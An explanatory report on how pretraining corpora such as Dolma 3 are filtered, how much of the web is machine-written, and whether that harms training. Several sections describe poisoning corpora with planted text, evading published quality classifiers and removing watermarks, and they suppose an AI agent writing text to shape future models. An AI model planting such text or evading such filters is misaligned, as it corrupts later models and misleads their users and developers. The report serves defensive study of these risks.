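# Filtering Machine-Written and Adversarial Text out of Pretraining Corpora

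## What a pretraining corpus is and what its filters are asked to remove

A pretraining corpus is the text on which developers first train a language model, before they teach it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. It gets most of its later knowledge and many of its habits from this stage. The text comes mostly from the web, and builders of open corpora usually take it from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2007 and now publishes a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, fetched in two weeks.

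Few builders would train a model on a raw web crawl, because it contains shop listings, error pages, pornography and many duplicates. They run it through a series of filters designed to remove this junk. Crawls now also contain pages that language models wrote, and pages that people or AI agents published to change how future models behave. How well the filters handle such text, and how much good human writing they discard in the process, depends first on what each filter does.

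### One page on its way into Dolma 3

Dolma 3 is the pretraining corpus for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It is a good example because Ai2 released the data, code and classifiers along with the models, which most developers do not do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole pipeline, with counts for nearly every step.

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a page on how to straighten a bent bicycle wheel, with a menu, adverts and readers' comments around the instructions. Common Crawl's crawler requests the page and stores its raw HTML, from which a corpus builder must first extract plain text. Common Crawl also offers a text version, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, judged it a poor starting point when it built its own corpus, FineWeb, in 2024. It extracted the text from the raw HTML instead,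 although this was one of the most expensive steps in its pipeline. Dolma 3's builders did the same with a different extraction tool on 104 crawls from 2013 to December 2024, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. The wheel page may account for dozens of these, since the crawler returns to the same address year after year.

The builders next apply rule-based filters, which are fixed tests that use no trained model. Checking web addresses against lists of banned words removes 0.9% of the documents. Length limits, which throw out very short and very long pages, remove 40%. Tests for too many symbols or too few letters remove another 22%, and a test for repeated text removes 12.5%. The builders also delete single lines such as "items in cart", and drop a page if little of it remains. A small classifier then estimates the language, and the builders keep only pages that it scores at 0.65 or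 higher for English. A last rule discards pages with many suspicious sentences, such as ones mostly in capitals. These steps leave 38.7 billion documents, or 15% of the starting number. The whole stage cost about $11,300 in computing, which explains why builders use rules so freely.

The builders deduplicate the pool in three passes. The first removes exact copies, including most copies of the wheel page, and leaves 12.8 billion documents. The second removes near-duplicates, which share most of their wording with another document. The builders measure the overlap between two documents by dividing the number of short word sequences that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If the overlap is about 80% or more, they keep only the document with the later crawl date. The third pass deletes long passages that recur across documents, such as a standard footer, but leaves at least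 one occurrence of each. After these passes, 9.7 billion documents remain.

A quality classifier is the first step that measures whether the wheel page is any good. It is a small trained model that scores pages by how closely they resemble text the builders judged useful. In Dolma 3, the classifier's good examples are mostly answers to questions and chat transcripts, and its bad examples are ordinary web pages. A second classifier assigns each page to one of 24 topics. Within each topic, the builders sort the pages into twenty tiers by score, discard the lowest 40% and repeat the best pages up to seven times in training. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the public release of the corpus as it stood just before this selection, keeps web pages in folders by topic and tier, so anyone can look up a given page's topic and tier.

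The final step, mixing, sets how much of each topic and source goes in. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to pick the proportions, which raised the share of science and software pages considerably. A page on bicycle wheels is probably less likely to be included than a page on chemistry. In the finished mix, web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%, with mathematics pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia making up the rest. The mix draws on about 3.15 billion web documents, one in eighty of those the builders started with. Most of the removed documents were copies or nearly empty pages, so the pipeline selects less strictly on content than that ratio suggests.

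Other builders order the steps differently. According to *OLMo* (2024), the first Dolma corpus went through a language filter, then quality and content filters, then deduplication. FineWeb applies some of its rules after deduplication. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model for phones, selects pages by language label during the download and orders the remaining steps so that the early ones discard as much as possible. *FLUX* (2026) checks web addresses first; its blocklist of domains removed only 0.26% of the tokens in a sample from a 2025 crawl.

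The share of pages a filter removes depends on when it runs, so it is a poor guide to how strict the filter is. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an English web corpus whose language filter ran before the rules on page content and removed around half of all documents. In Dolma 3, the language filter ran late and removed 2.4%, presumably because earlier rules had already removed most of the non-English pages for other faults. Ettinger and colleagues point out that their rules give the same result in any order, which let them move a slow one towards the end to save money. Swapping deduplication and quality scoring can change the result, because deduplication compares pages with one another and the copy it keeps depends on which pages are still in the pool.

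### Four numbers for judging a filter

A corpus builder might have 100 pages, 80 written by people and 20 by a language model. The builder runs an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a text is machine-written, and discards the pages it flags.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Human-written | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Recall is the share of unwanted pages that the filter catches, 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are unwanted, 12 of 18, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written pages that the detector wrongly flags, 6 of 80, or 7.5%. The retention rate is the share of all pages that the filter lets through, 82%. Filtering reduced the machine-written share of the pool from 20% to just under 10%, but it also removed six human-written pages.

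Precision depends heavily on how common the unwanted text is. If only 2 of the 100 pages were machine-written, the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, would flag an average of 1.2 of them and 7.35 human-written pages. Its precision would drop to 14%, so about six of every seven deleted pages would be ones the builder wanted. The same problem affects any search for rare text in a web crawl, and deliberately planted text is surely much rarer than two pages in a hundred.

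A filter can also remove few pages by mistake and still leave many of its targets in the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues tested their topic classifier on 20,000 labelled pages. When it labelled a page "adult content", it was right 89% of the time, but it found only 57.5% of the adult pages.

Those researchers could compute precision and recall because somebody had labelled the pages beforehand. Pipeline builders usually have no such labels, and they publish only how much each rule removed. This gives the retention rate but not precision or recall. A rule that removes 40% of a crawl may have near-zero recall on the text that worries the reader.

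### Junk, ordinary machine text and adversarial text

Corpus builders have always tried to remove spam and junk, such as keyword lists, pages that contain only menus, text with broken encoding, and the same advert repeated across thousands of sites. Such text is obviously bad. It tends to be repetitive, oddly short or full of symbols, and filtering rules measure these properties.

Ordinary machine-written pages are a newer worry. A shop owner has a chatbot draft product descriptions, or a travel site generates a guide to every town in Portugal. The people who publish these pages want customers or advertising money and have no interest in future language models. Whether a builder should remove such pages is debatable. The Olmo 3 team deliberately trained its models on machine-written text in a later training stage, including 5.6 billion tokens of mathematics pages that another model had rewritten,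 and measured gains in mathematics from doing so. Builders have less control over machine-written pages from the open web, because they don't know how many there are or which model wrote them. Hugging Face knew of no foolproof method for detecting them when it built FineWeb.

Adversarial text is text that someone places on the web to change how a future model behaves. This definition depends on the author's purpose, which can't be reliably identified from the text itself. For example, an author who wants future models to favour one aircraft maker over another could publish hundreds of accurate, readable articles about the favoured firm's strengths and never mention its faults. A careful editor who saw only one of them would have every reason to keep it, because the harm comes from the collection as a whole. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) use roughly similar material in *Pretraining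 Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their short questions and answers favour one company over its rival, though with little regard for whether the preference is justified. They note that existing curation filters look for low-quality text, score whole documents, and were not designed to detect adversarial insertions. A comment planted beneath a hobbyist's bicycle article would therefore get its score largely from the article.

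The adversary may be a person, a company, a government or an AI agent, meaning a language model that runs with tools and some freedom to act. The agent case is more speculative than the others. *Mind Viruses* (2026) shows that messages from one AI agent can shift what other agents talk about and do, in one example making them more enthusiastic about whale welfare. But the researchers set up the first agent to spread the idea, and the agents influenced each other while running, without any training. An agent that writes for the next generation's pretraining corpus for its own reasons remains hypothetical. The possibility deserves attention mainly because filters would face the same problem whoever the author was, and because an agent would have abilities that earlier abusers of the web lacked.

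Adversarial text might have no harmful meaning. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) studies how unwanted traits pass from one model to another through text whose meaning is neutral, when developers train the second model on the first's output. The effect may well be weaker in a web corpus, where such text would be far more diluted. If it does carry over, people could not find the offending pages by reading them, even with unlimited time.

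Nobody has a labelled sample of the adversarial text already on the web, so nobody can measure a filter's recall on it directly. Instead, researchers plant their own text in copies of crawled pages and count how much gets through the filters. Using this method, Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment planted on a random crawled page would have about a 0.13% chance of reaching a corpus like Dolma 3.

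### Watermarks, and what an adversarial agent can do

A watermark is a statistical mark that a model's owner adds to its output during generation in order to recognise the text later. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split in half before each new token, and the sampling program makes tokens in the favoured half slightly more likely, which readers don't notice. Someone with the key can recreate each split and count the tokens that fall in the favoured half. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 should do so, with a standard deviation of about 7 (√(200 × ½ × ½)). A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance.

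A watermark depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. The program that chooses each token adds it, so a person or agent running an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) can leave it out. Rewording by another model or a human editor also weakens the watermark, because the new words no longer follow the key. The surplus of words that follow the key shrinks towards zero as more of the text changes. To check a crawl, a corpus builder would also need every provider's keys or help. Watermarks can therefore help a builder find ordinary machine-written pages from cooperating companies, but an agent that wants to stay hidden can avoid leaving one.

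Graf and colleagues set out what an adversary can do, and their assumptions suit an AI agent as well as a person with automated tools. The adversary can use the web as any visitor or site owner can, and can run any curation tool that developers have published. It has no access to the developer's training code, data or model weights, and does not know which pages the crawler will visit. It may want to reach a model's users by shifting the model's claims and recommendations, or to damage the model itself.

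Spammers have long posted text in bulk under similar limits, but producing that text is now much cheaper. A spammer who needed text for ten thousand pages used to copy one template with small alterations, because ten thousand separate texts weren't worth paying for, and deduplication could catch the copies. A language model can word every version differently for very little money, so a filter that compares wording finds far fewer matches. The model also writes fluently, so the rules against symbols, repetition and broken sentences catch little.

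The third advantage is that some filters are public. Ai2 and Hugging Face publish the classifiers they use to score pages, which lets other researchers check and reuse the work. An adversary can run its drafts through the same classifiers and learn their scores before publishing anything. In principle a spammer could have done this too, but would have had to pay for more writing after each rejected draft, whereas an agent can produce another at once. The scores are useful only to the extent that the published filter matches the one a developer uses, and commercial laboratories mostly keep theirs private. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an adversary would gain from knowing a pipeline in detail.

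## How much of the crawl is machine-written, and whether that harms training

How much a corpus builder can trust a detector's flags depends on how much machine-written text the crawl contains. Few pages are labeled by authorship, so researchers estimate the share by running a detector over a sample of pages and counting the flags. Four teams published such estimates in 2026, with headline figures ranging from 10% to 50%. Most of that spread arises because the teams counted different things, but one disagreement is harder to explain.

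### A tenth of all pages, a third of recent ones

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives made between January 2021 and July 2026. They used Open Pangram, a publicly downloadable detector from the company Pangram, to score each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written). They counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the count includes pages that a person wrote and a model then edited substantially. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages reached that score.

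A crawl includes pages that predate ChatGPT, so the Pew Research Center team looked separately at pages with a publication date after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released it. The detector flagged 35% of those. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that they are not a random subset. They may well over-represent news sites and blogs, where automated articles are common.

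If the detector would flag 35% of all recent pages, dated or not, and 1% of older ones, the overall figure would be 10% if recent pages made up about 26% of the crawl. If they make up more than that, undated recent pages must contain less machine-written text than dated ones, and 35% is too high for recent pages in general.

The 1% for older pages comes from the same study, in which Open Pangram flagged about that share of pages in crawls from 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing model output. Pangram's commercial model flagged far fewer pages from the same period, so most of those early flags were probably mistakes. Running a detector on old crawls is a convenient way to measure its false positive rate on real web pages without hand-labeling them.

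Pew also ran 62,370 pages from seven of the crawls through the commercial model to see whether the choice of detector mattered. The two models gave the same verdict on 96% of pages. That sounds close to perfect, but most pages are human-written, and two detectors that nearly always return "human" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that takes out the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

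A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Pew's kappa was 0.61 with 96% observed agreement, which implies a chance agreement of about 90%. If both models flag the same share of pages, that share is about 5.4%, and each model flags only about 63% of the pages the other flags. The two models' totals are close, so the count is fairly reliable. But a builder who deleted the flagged pages would remove a noticeably different set depending on the model.

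### Correcting a count for the detector's mistakes

A raw count of flags has two errors in it. The detector misses some machine-written pages, which makes the count too low, and flags some human-written ones, which makes it too high. If the true machine-written share is s, the recall r and the false positive rate f, the flagged share q is

q = r × s + f × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives the true share:

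s = (q − f) / (r − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose the false positive rate is 1%, as the early crawls suggest, and the recall is 90%, which is an assumption. If the detector flags 10% of pages, the true machine-written share is 9/89, or 10.1%. The correction is small because, out of every 100 pages, the detector misses about one machine-written page and wrongly flags about one human-written page. If the detector flags only 2%, the true share is 1/89, or 1.1%, and almost half of the flagged pages are human-written. The first signs of growth in early 2023, when flagged shares were around 2%, are therefore much less certain than the later figures.

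Recall is the weak point in the calculation. Pages from before ChatGPT give the false positive rate, but nobody has a labelled sample of machine-written pages from the web of 2026, so researchers have to use recall measured on test collections. The recall value matters more as the flagged share rises. With a recall of 72.5% instead of 90%, the 10% becomes 12.6%. The 35% for dated recent pages becomes 38% at 90% recall and 48% at 72.5%.

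The 72.5% recall figure comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They measured it for Open Pangram on fully machine-written English text, using collections that Pangram had not trained the detector on. When they included a collection that overlapped with the training data, the apparent recall rose to about 90%. They calculate that using the higher value would have made their estimate of the machine-written share about 20% too low.

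### The same crawl, counted again

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated the detector's error rates and the machine-written share together, separately for different kinds of page, instead of applying the correction once with fixed error rates. They also carried the uncertainty in the error rates through to the result. They treated flags in the 30 crawls from before 2022 as false positives. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a model had written or edited. The estimate was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

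This study and the one by Bestvater and colleagues used the same open detector on Common Crawl pages from one month apart, but one reports that 10% of English pages are machine-written and the other about a third.

Error correction explains little of this difference. Visokay and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 4.5% on English-only pages. With that rate and a recall of 72.5%, the detector would flag about 27% of pages if the true share were 32.8%, still far more than 10%. The choice of pages explains more. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which were 58% of all the pages Common Crawl captured over the period. If every page the Pew team flagged was that long, and English pages have a similar proportion of long ones, the flagged share among long pages would be about 17%.

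The rest may come from how each team prepared the text and where it set the cut-off. The Pew team used Common Crawl's text version of each page, which often includes menus and footers around the article. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first. A few machine-written paragraphs among fifty menu items could easily score lower than the same paragraphs alone. This is a guess, since neither team tested it.

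False positive rates also depend heavily on the setup. Visokay and colleagues set their cut-off so that Open Pangram would flag 1% of the human-written text in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of old English web pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. To check that these pages were human-written, the team ran 20,100 old pages through Pangram's newest commercial model. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Open Pangram's mistakes also clustered by website, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates more than to prose.

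The higher estimate is biased slightly downward, because its correction counts any machine-written text in the old crawls as a false positive and so removes too much. The estimate also depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. The team used a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, but on crawled pages its estimated recall was barely different from its false positive rate, so it was little better than guessing. The 17% for non-English pages is the team's least certain figure, because they measured a recall of only 36% for languages other than English, on a single collection of texts from 2023-era models.

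For the machine-written share of English pages, 10% is close to a minimum, and a third is plausible for pages with a reasonable amount of text, which are the pages that builders keep. Existing corpora contain less. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that the English-only share was about 16% in January 2025. Dolma 3 stops at December 2024, and most of its 104 crawls predate ChatGPT, so the share in its pool before filtering should be well below that.

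### New websites and new articles

Two other counts cover only new material. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They extracted the longest paragraph from the earliest saved copy of each page, discarded pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words, and ran the remaining paragraphs through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as written by a model or with a model's help. This matches Pew's figure for recent pages with dates, but Pew's pages come from a crawl made more than a year later, so the agreement may be partly luck.

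Graphite, a marketing agency, reports the highest share. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, each with a publication date and at least 100 words. Graphite ran each through three commercial detectors, including GPTZero, and averaged the results. It counted an article as primarily machine-written if most of the text was machine-written or machine-assisted, or if GPTZero classified it as machine-written or mixed. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles met that test. The share reached 48% after two years and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

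In Graphite's own tests, each detector wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors missed, on average, 2% or fewer of the articles that Graphite generated with three current models. Correcting for these errors changes the estimated share of machine-written articles only from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite generated its test articles from short summaries and did not test drafts that people had edited. If the detectors caught only 80% of real machine-written web articles, the true share would be about 62%.

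Graphite has already revised its estimate of how much of the web is machine-written once because of the detector. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* describes an earlier version based on 65,000 pages and a single detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles. The newer estimates are 3.3 percentage points lower on average. Both versions contradict a 2022 report by Europol, the EU's police agency, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

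| Count | Pages counted | Machine-written or edited | Corrected for detector error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in the July 2026 crawl | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | No |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with 500 or more characters, August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages in that group | 32.8% | Yes |
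| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% | No |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, early 2026 | 49.9% (mostly machine-written) | No |

The table mixes two quantities that are easy to confuse. The share of new pages can level off while the share of all pages keeps rising, because new pages gradually replace old ones in each crawl. This goes some way towards reconciling Graphite's plateau with Visokay and colleagues' finding that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 afterwards. It doesn't go all the way. If half of all new pages were machine-written and that proportion stayed the same, the overall share would climb towards half more and more slowly. Faster growth suggests that machine-written text is spreading in pages that are not articles, such as product descriptions and company pages. Visokay and colleagues found that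 nearly four-fifths of the increase came from the websites with the fewest links from important sites, a group made up largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. (The share also varies by domain: Pew's detector flagged .com pages about ten times as often as .edu pages.)

These counts are not fully independent, because they all use a Pangram detector, alone or with others. A weakness common to Pangram's models would affect every figure in the table. Visokay and colleagues found signs of such a weakness, because the commercial model was much more likely to miss a text if the open model had missed it too. Pangram also gave free access or a research grant to two of the academic teams, which both state that it had no say in their research.

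None of the counts covers individual short texts, such as a comment or review. Visokay and colleagues explain that a page of comments can be long enough to enter their sample, but the detector scores it as one document. A crawl could therefore contain many machine-written comments, including planted ones like those in Graf and colleagues' experiments, without much effect on these figures.

### Model collapse

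A builder who accepts these estimates still has to decide whether ordinary machine-written text harms training. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised one concern in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). He said today's models are good because people put knowledge on the web without using AI, and asked what later models would learn from if people stopped.

Model collapse is the degradation that can build up when models train on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Each model reproduces its training text imperfectly. A model trained only on that output adds its own errors to the ones it inherits, and rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 100,000 training documents, and a model generates 100,000 documents for its successor, each with the same 1 in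 100,000 chance of containing the fact. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains it, in which case the successor can't learn the fact.

The standard reply is that developers don't throw away the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that collapse depends on replacing old data with new, and that letting human and machine-written text accumulate together can avoid it. A toy case shows why accumulation helps. A "model" learns only one number, the average of some quantity with variance σ², from n human examples. Its expected squared error is σ²/n.

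Suppose each later model learns only from n examples that the previous model produced. Every generation then adds a new error of the same size, so the expected squared error after t generations is t × σ²/n. Now suppose instead that each model learns from the n human examples and from n examples by every earlier model. By generation t, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data, so its error counts for 1/t². The total is

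(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

If developers add each generation's data to the existing pool, the error never exceeds about 1.65 times its original value of σ²/n, however many generations follow. After ten generations it is 1.55 times the original, even though human examples have fallen to a tenth of the pool. If developers replace the data each generation instead, the error after ten generations is 10 times the original.

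Corpus builders are much closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Dolma 3 uses crawls going back to 2013, and Common Crawl keeps its old archives. But the toy case assumes that each model's errors are random, and some are not. Suppose every model also shifts its output by a fixed amount b in one direction, for example towards a more cheerful tone. After ten generations of replacement, the total shift is 9b. With accumulation, it is b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 1.9b, and it keeps growing slowly with each generation. Keeping the human text stops random errors from building up but only slows the growth of a consistent bias.

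Dolezal and colleagues looked for biases of this sort on the web. Websites that the detector classified as machine-written or machine-assisted had an average score for similarity in meaning 33% higher than human-written ones, and an average score for positive sentiment slightly more than twice as high. Months with more machine-written text also had less variety of meaning and more positive pages. The researchers tested four other common complaints, including that the web is becoming less accurate and more uniform in style, and found no statistically significant evidence for any of them. With fewer than three years of monthly data, they could have missed a small effect. They trained no models, so the study can show that the text going into training is changing but not how the change affects a model. They also leave open whether collapse would happen when each model trains on the output of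 many different companies' models, as is normal on the web.

### Training with and without machine-written text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare ordinary web text with two kinds of machine-written text. These were rephrased text, where a model rewrites an existing document, and textbook-style text, which a model generates largely from what it learned in training.

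At the larger data sizes, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy at predicting unseen text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. The best proportion of rephrased text depended on the size of the model and the amount of data, and settled at around 30%. Rephrasing with a larger model didn't necessarily give better training data than rephrasing with a small one of about 8 billion parameters.

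Models trained on textbook-style text alone did worse, making notably larger errors in many subject areas, particularly with little data. Even mixtures that contained it showed the patterns that model collapse predicts, which weakens the argument that keeping human text alongside is enough to prevent collapse. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on collapse mixed. They also studied only one round of training on machine-written text, so their results don't show what would happen after several.

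*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are deduplicated web text and 1.9 trillion are synthetic. The synthetic share is close to the 30% that Kang and colleagues found best. The team scored web pages for quality and used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite the worst ones in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter. The model also rewrote the best pages in several forms, including question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts, to get more training text out of them. The team then deleted incomplete results and stock openings that introduced the paraphrase.

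Su and colleagues compared Nemotron-CC with DCLM, an earlier open corpus from Common Crawl, by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the model trained on the full Nemotron-CC scored 53.0 and the one trained on DCLM scored 53.4. A model trained on a smaller selection of the best Nemotron-CC material, nearly half of it synthetic, scored 59.0. These results show that a model trained on a large amount of machine-written text can perform at least as well as comparable models, but they don't isolate the effect of the synthetic text, because the corpora also differ in how their builders extracted and selected pages.

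NVIDIA's researchers had much better conditions than a builder who finds machine-written pages in a crawl. They chose the source documents, knew which model did the rewriting and could remove the synthetic portion at any time. On the open web, a retired engineer who asks a chatbot to tidy up his notes produces something like rephrased text. A site that generates a guide to every town in Portugal from a list of names produces something closer to the textbook-style kind, probably with less care. The key question is how much of the web's machine-written text is of each kind, and nobody has measured it. Pangram's commercial detector separates assisted from fully generated text, but none of the counts above measures how much of the generated text started from a human document.

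Only one of these experiments tests machine-written text as it occurs in a crawl. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo used FineWeb, which *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes as 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl archives. They trained models on three versions of the data: with its machine-written text left in, with that text removed, and with part of the human text removed instead. The last version shows whether a difference comes from the kind of text removed or from having less data. The model trained without the machine-written text performed better, and the researchers conclude that such text "seems to deteriorate" a model's abilities.

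The result is worth taking seriously, but it depends on a detector from UncovAI, a company that sells detection. The experiment removed whatever that detector flagged. Most of FineWeb's crawls are from before ChatGPT, so machine-written pages are probably a small part of the dataset. If they make up 3%, and the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, more than a quarter of the flagged pages would be human-written. If many of those were templates and repetitive listings, as in Visokay and colleagues' old crawls, removing them could improve a model regardless of who wrote them. A comparison run that removed the same number of low-quality human-written pages would help show whether the improvement came from removing machine-written text or low-quality text.

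The evidence so far gives builders little reason to remove all ordinary machine-written text to improve quality, as long as plenty of human text remains. Filtering would also miss some of it. At the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured, a builder who ran Open Pangram on 1,000 English pages, 328 of them machine-written, would delete about 238 of those and about 30 human-written pages. About 12% of the remaining pages would still be machine-written.

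Planted text is another reason to look for machine-written pages, since an adversary will probably use a model to write it. But the detector in this example flags 268 of every 1,000 pages, and nearly all of them are harmless, such as shop copy and travel guides. Even if it caught every planted page, the share of planted pages in the flagged set would be less than four times their share in the whole crawl.

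## Choosing and weighting sources

A detector classifies a page by its wording, which the page's writer fully controls. Corpus builders can also select pages by address, subject or crawl date. These filters take little compute, and fluent prose does not help an adversary whose website the builder has excluded. However, an address can keep its good reputation after the text there changes.

### Blocklists and trusted sites

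A blocklist is a list of web addresses or domains whose pages the builder discards. Builders commonly apply it before extracting any text, as *From Data to Device* describes, to avoid processing pages they won't keep. Blocklists tend to remove little text (0.26% of tokens in the *FLUX* sample), but they work regardless of how a page is worded. Once a researcher has traced a campaign to fifty websites, a builder can delete them all, including articles that a careful editor would have kept. The list offers no protection until somebody finds the campaign, and its operators can register a new domain for a few dollars.

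A builder can instead keep only sites on a trusted list. Many corpora include Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, as separate sources, but these are small beside the crawl, as Wettig, Lo and colleagues point out in *Organize the Web* (2025). The rest of the crawl has too many sites for anyone to check by hand. In their sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer.

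A corpus builder can save work by trusting certain address endings instead of checking each site. Only US government bodies can register a .gov domain, and .edu belongs almost entirely to American colleges and universities. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 9.35% of .com pages, 4.59% of .org pages, 1.03% of .edu pages and 0.76% of .gov pages. A builder can multiply these rates by the number of pages in each group to estimate how many flagged and unflagged pages would be lost by keeping only some endings.

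| Endings kept | Pages | Flagged pages (approx.) | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 49,719 | 4,158 | 8.4% |
| .org, .edu and .gov | 8,603 | 313 | 3.6% |
| .edu and .gov | 2,240 | 21 | 0.9% |

Keeping only .edu and .gov pages would cut the flagged share to about 1%, but keep only 4.5% of the pages. If every flag is correct, the rule has a recall of 99.5% and a precision of 8.7%, because it deletes about 43,300 human-written pages to remove 4,100 machine-written ones. Some of the 21 remaining flags are probably mistakes, since the detector flagged about 0.5% of .edu and .gov pages in early 2021. The remaining corpus would presumably contain many course descriptions and government notices, and very few recipes, product reviews or diaries.

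The rule hinders adversaries, who can't simply register a .gov address. But many university sites host student pages, mailing lists and public wikis, and the rule keeps whatever outsiders post there. The software developer Simon Willison describes how AI agents made about 13,000 edits to a dormant German wiki for developers in one week in June 2026. A corpus builder who trusted that wiki for its old articles would have taken in the new text as well.

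### Ranking sites by incoming links

Search engines have long used links as a sign of reputation, on the theory that people link to sites they find useful. Common Crawl also uses links to decide which hosts to visit and how many pages to take from each, where a host is a website's full name, such as en.wikipedia.org. It scores hosts by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily a crawler could reach a host by following links from other hosts. Each of the other hosts adds 1 divided by the number of links on its shortest route to the host being scored. If 100 hosts link to a host directly and another 1,000 are two links away, they add 100 + 1,000/2 = 600 to its score.

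Common Crawl selects sources before any corpus builder does. Malte Ostendorff of the Common Crawl Foundation tested how well this selection works in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). He scored about three million documents from an early 2024 crawl with ten of the classifiers that builders use, then simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the documents. Visiting the most central hosts first collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting hosts at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler that knew in advance which hosts had the best pages would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Favouring central hosts also roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de) in the result.

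Language explains part of this. The classifier behind the DCLM corpus gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, so a ranking that mixes languages can look worse than it is. Among English hosts alone, central sites did score slightly higher. Earlier work also found little value in links. *Craw4LLM* (2025) criticises crawlers for favouring heavily linked pages over useful ones, when corpus builders often discard more than 90% of what a crawl collects. Ostendorff reports that, in its simulation, models trained on the most-linked pages reached 69.5% of the performance of an ideal selection, compared with 78.1% for models trained on randomly crawled pages.

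A page's host still helps predict its score. Ostendorff found that between 43% and 62% of the variation in page scores lay between hosts, and the rest lay between pages on the same host. Even a small sample of pages is therefore useful for comparing hosts. If the split is even, averaging three pages from a host cuts the within-host part to a third, so host differences account for 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/3), or 75%, of the variation in those averages. In his simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages per host and then fetched more from the best hosts collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as one that treated every host alike. But rules about hosts can't detect differences between pages on the same host, so they would miss a planted page on a good site.

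Peripheral sites also have some value for training. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, ranked hosts by how often they lie on the shortest route between two others, then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens each. An equal mix of pages from central and peripheral hosts averaged 41.4% across 23 tests, against 39.8% for pages sampled uniformly from the whole pool. Adding a quality classifier's scores raised the average to 43.8%, but some of that gain may come from the classifier alone. A ranking based on a relative of PageRank, Google's original measure of link reputation, gave no improvement.

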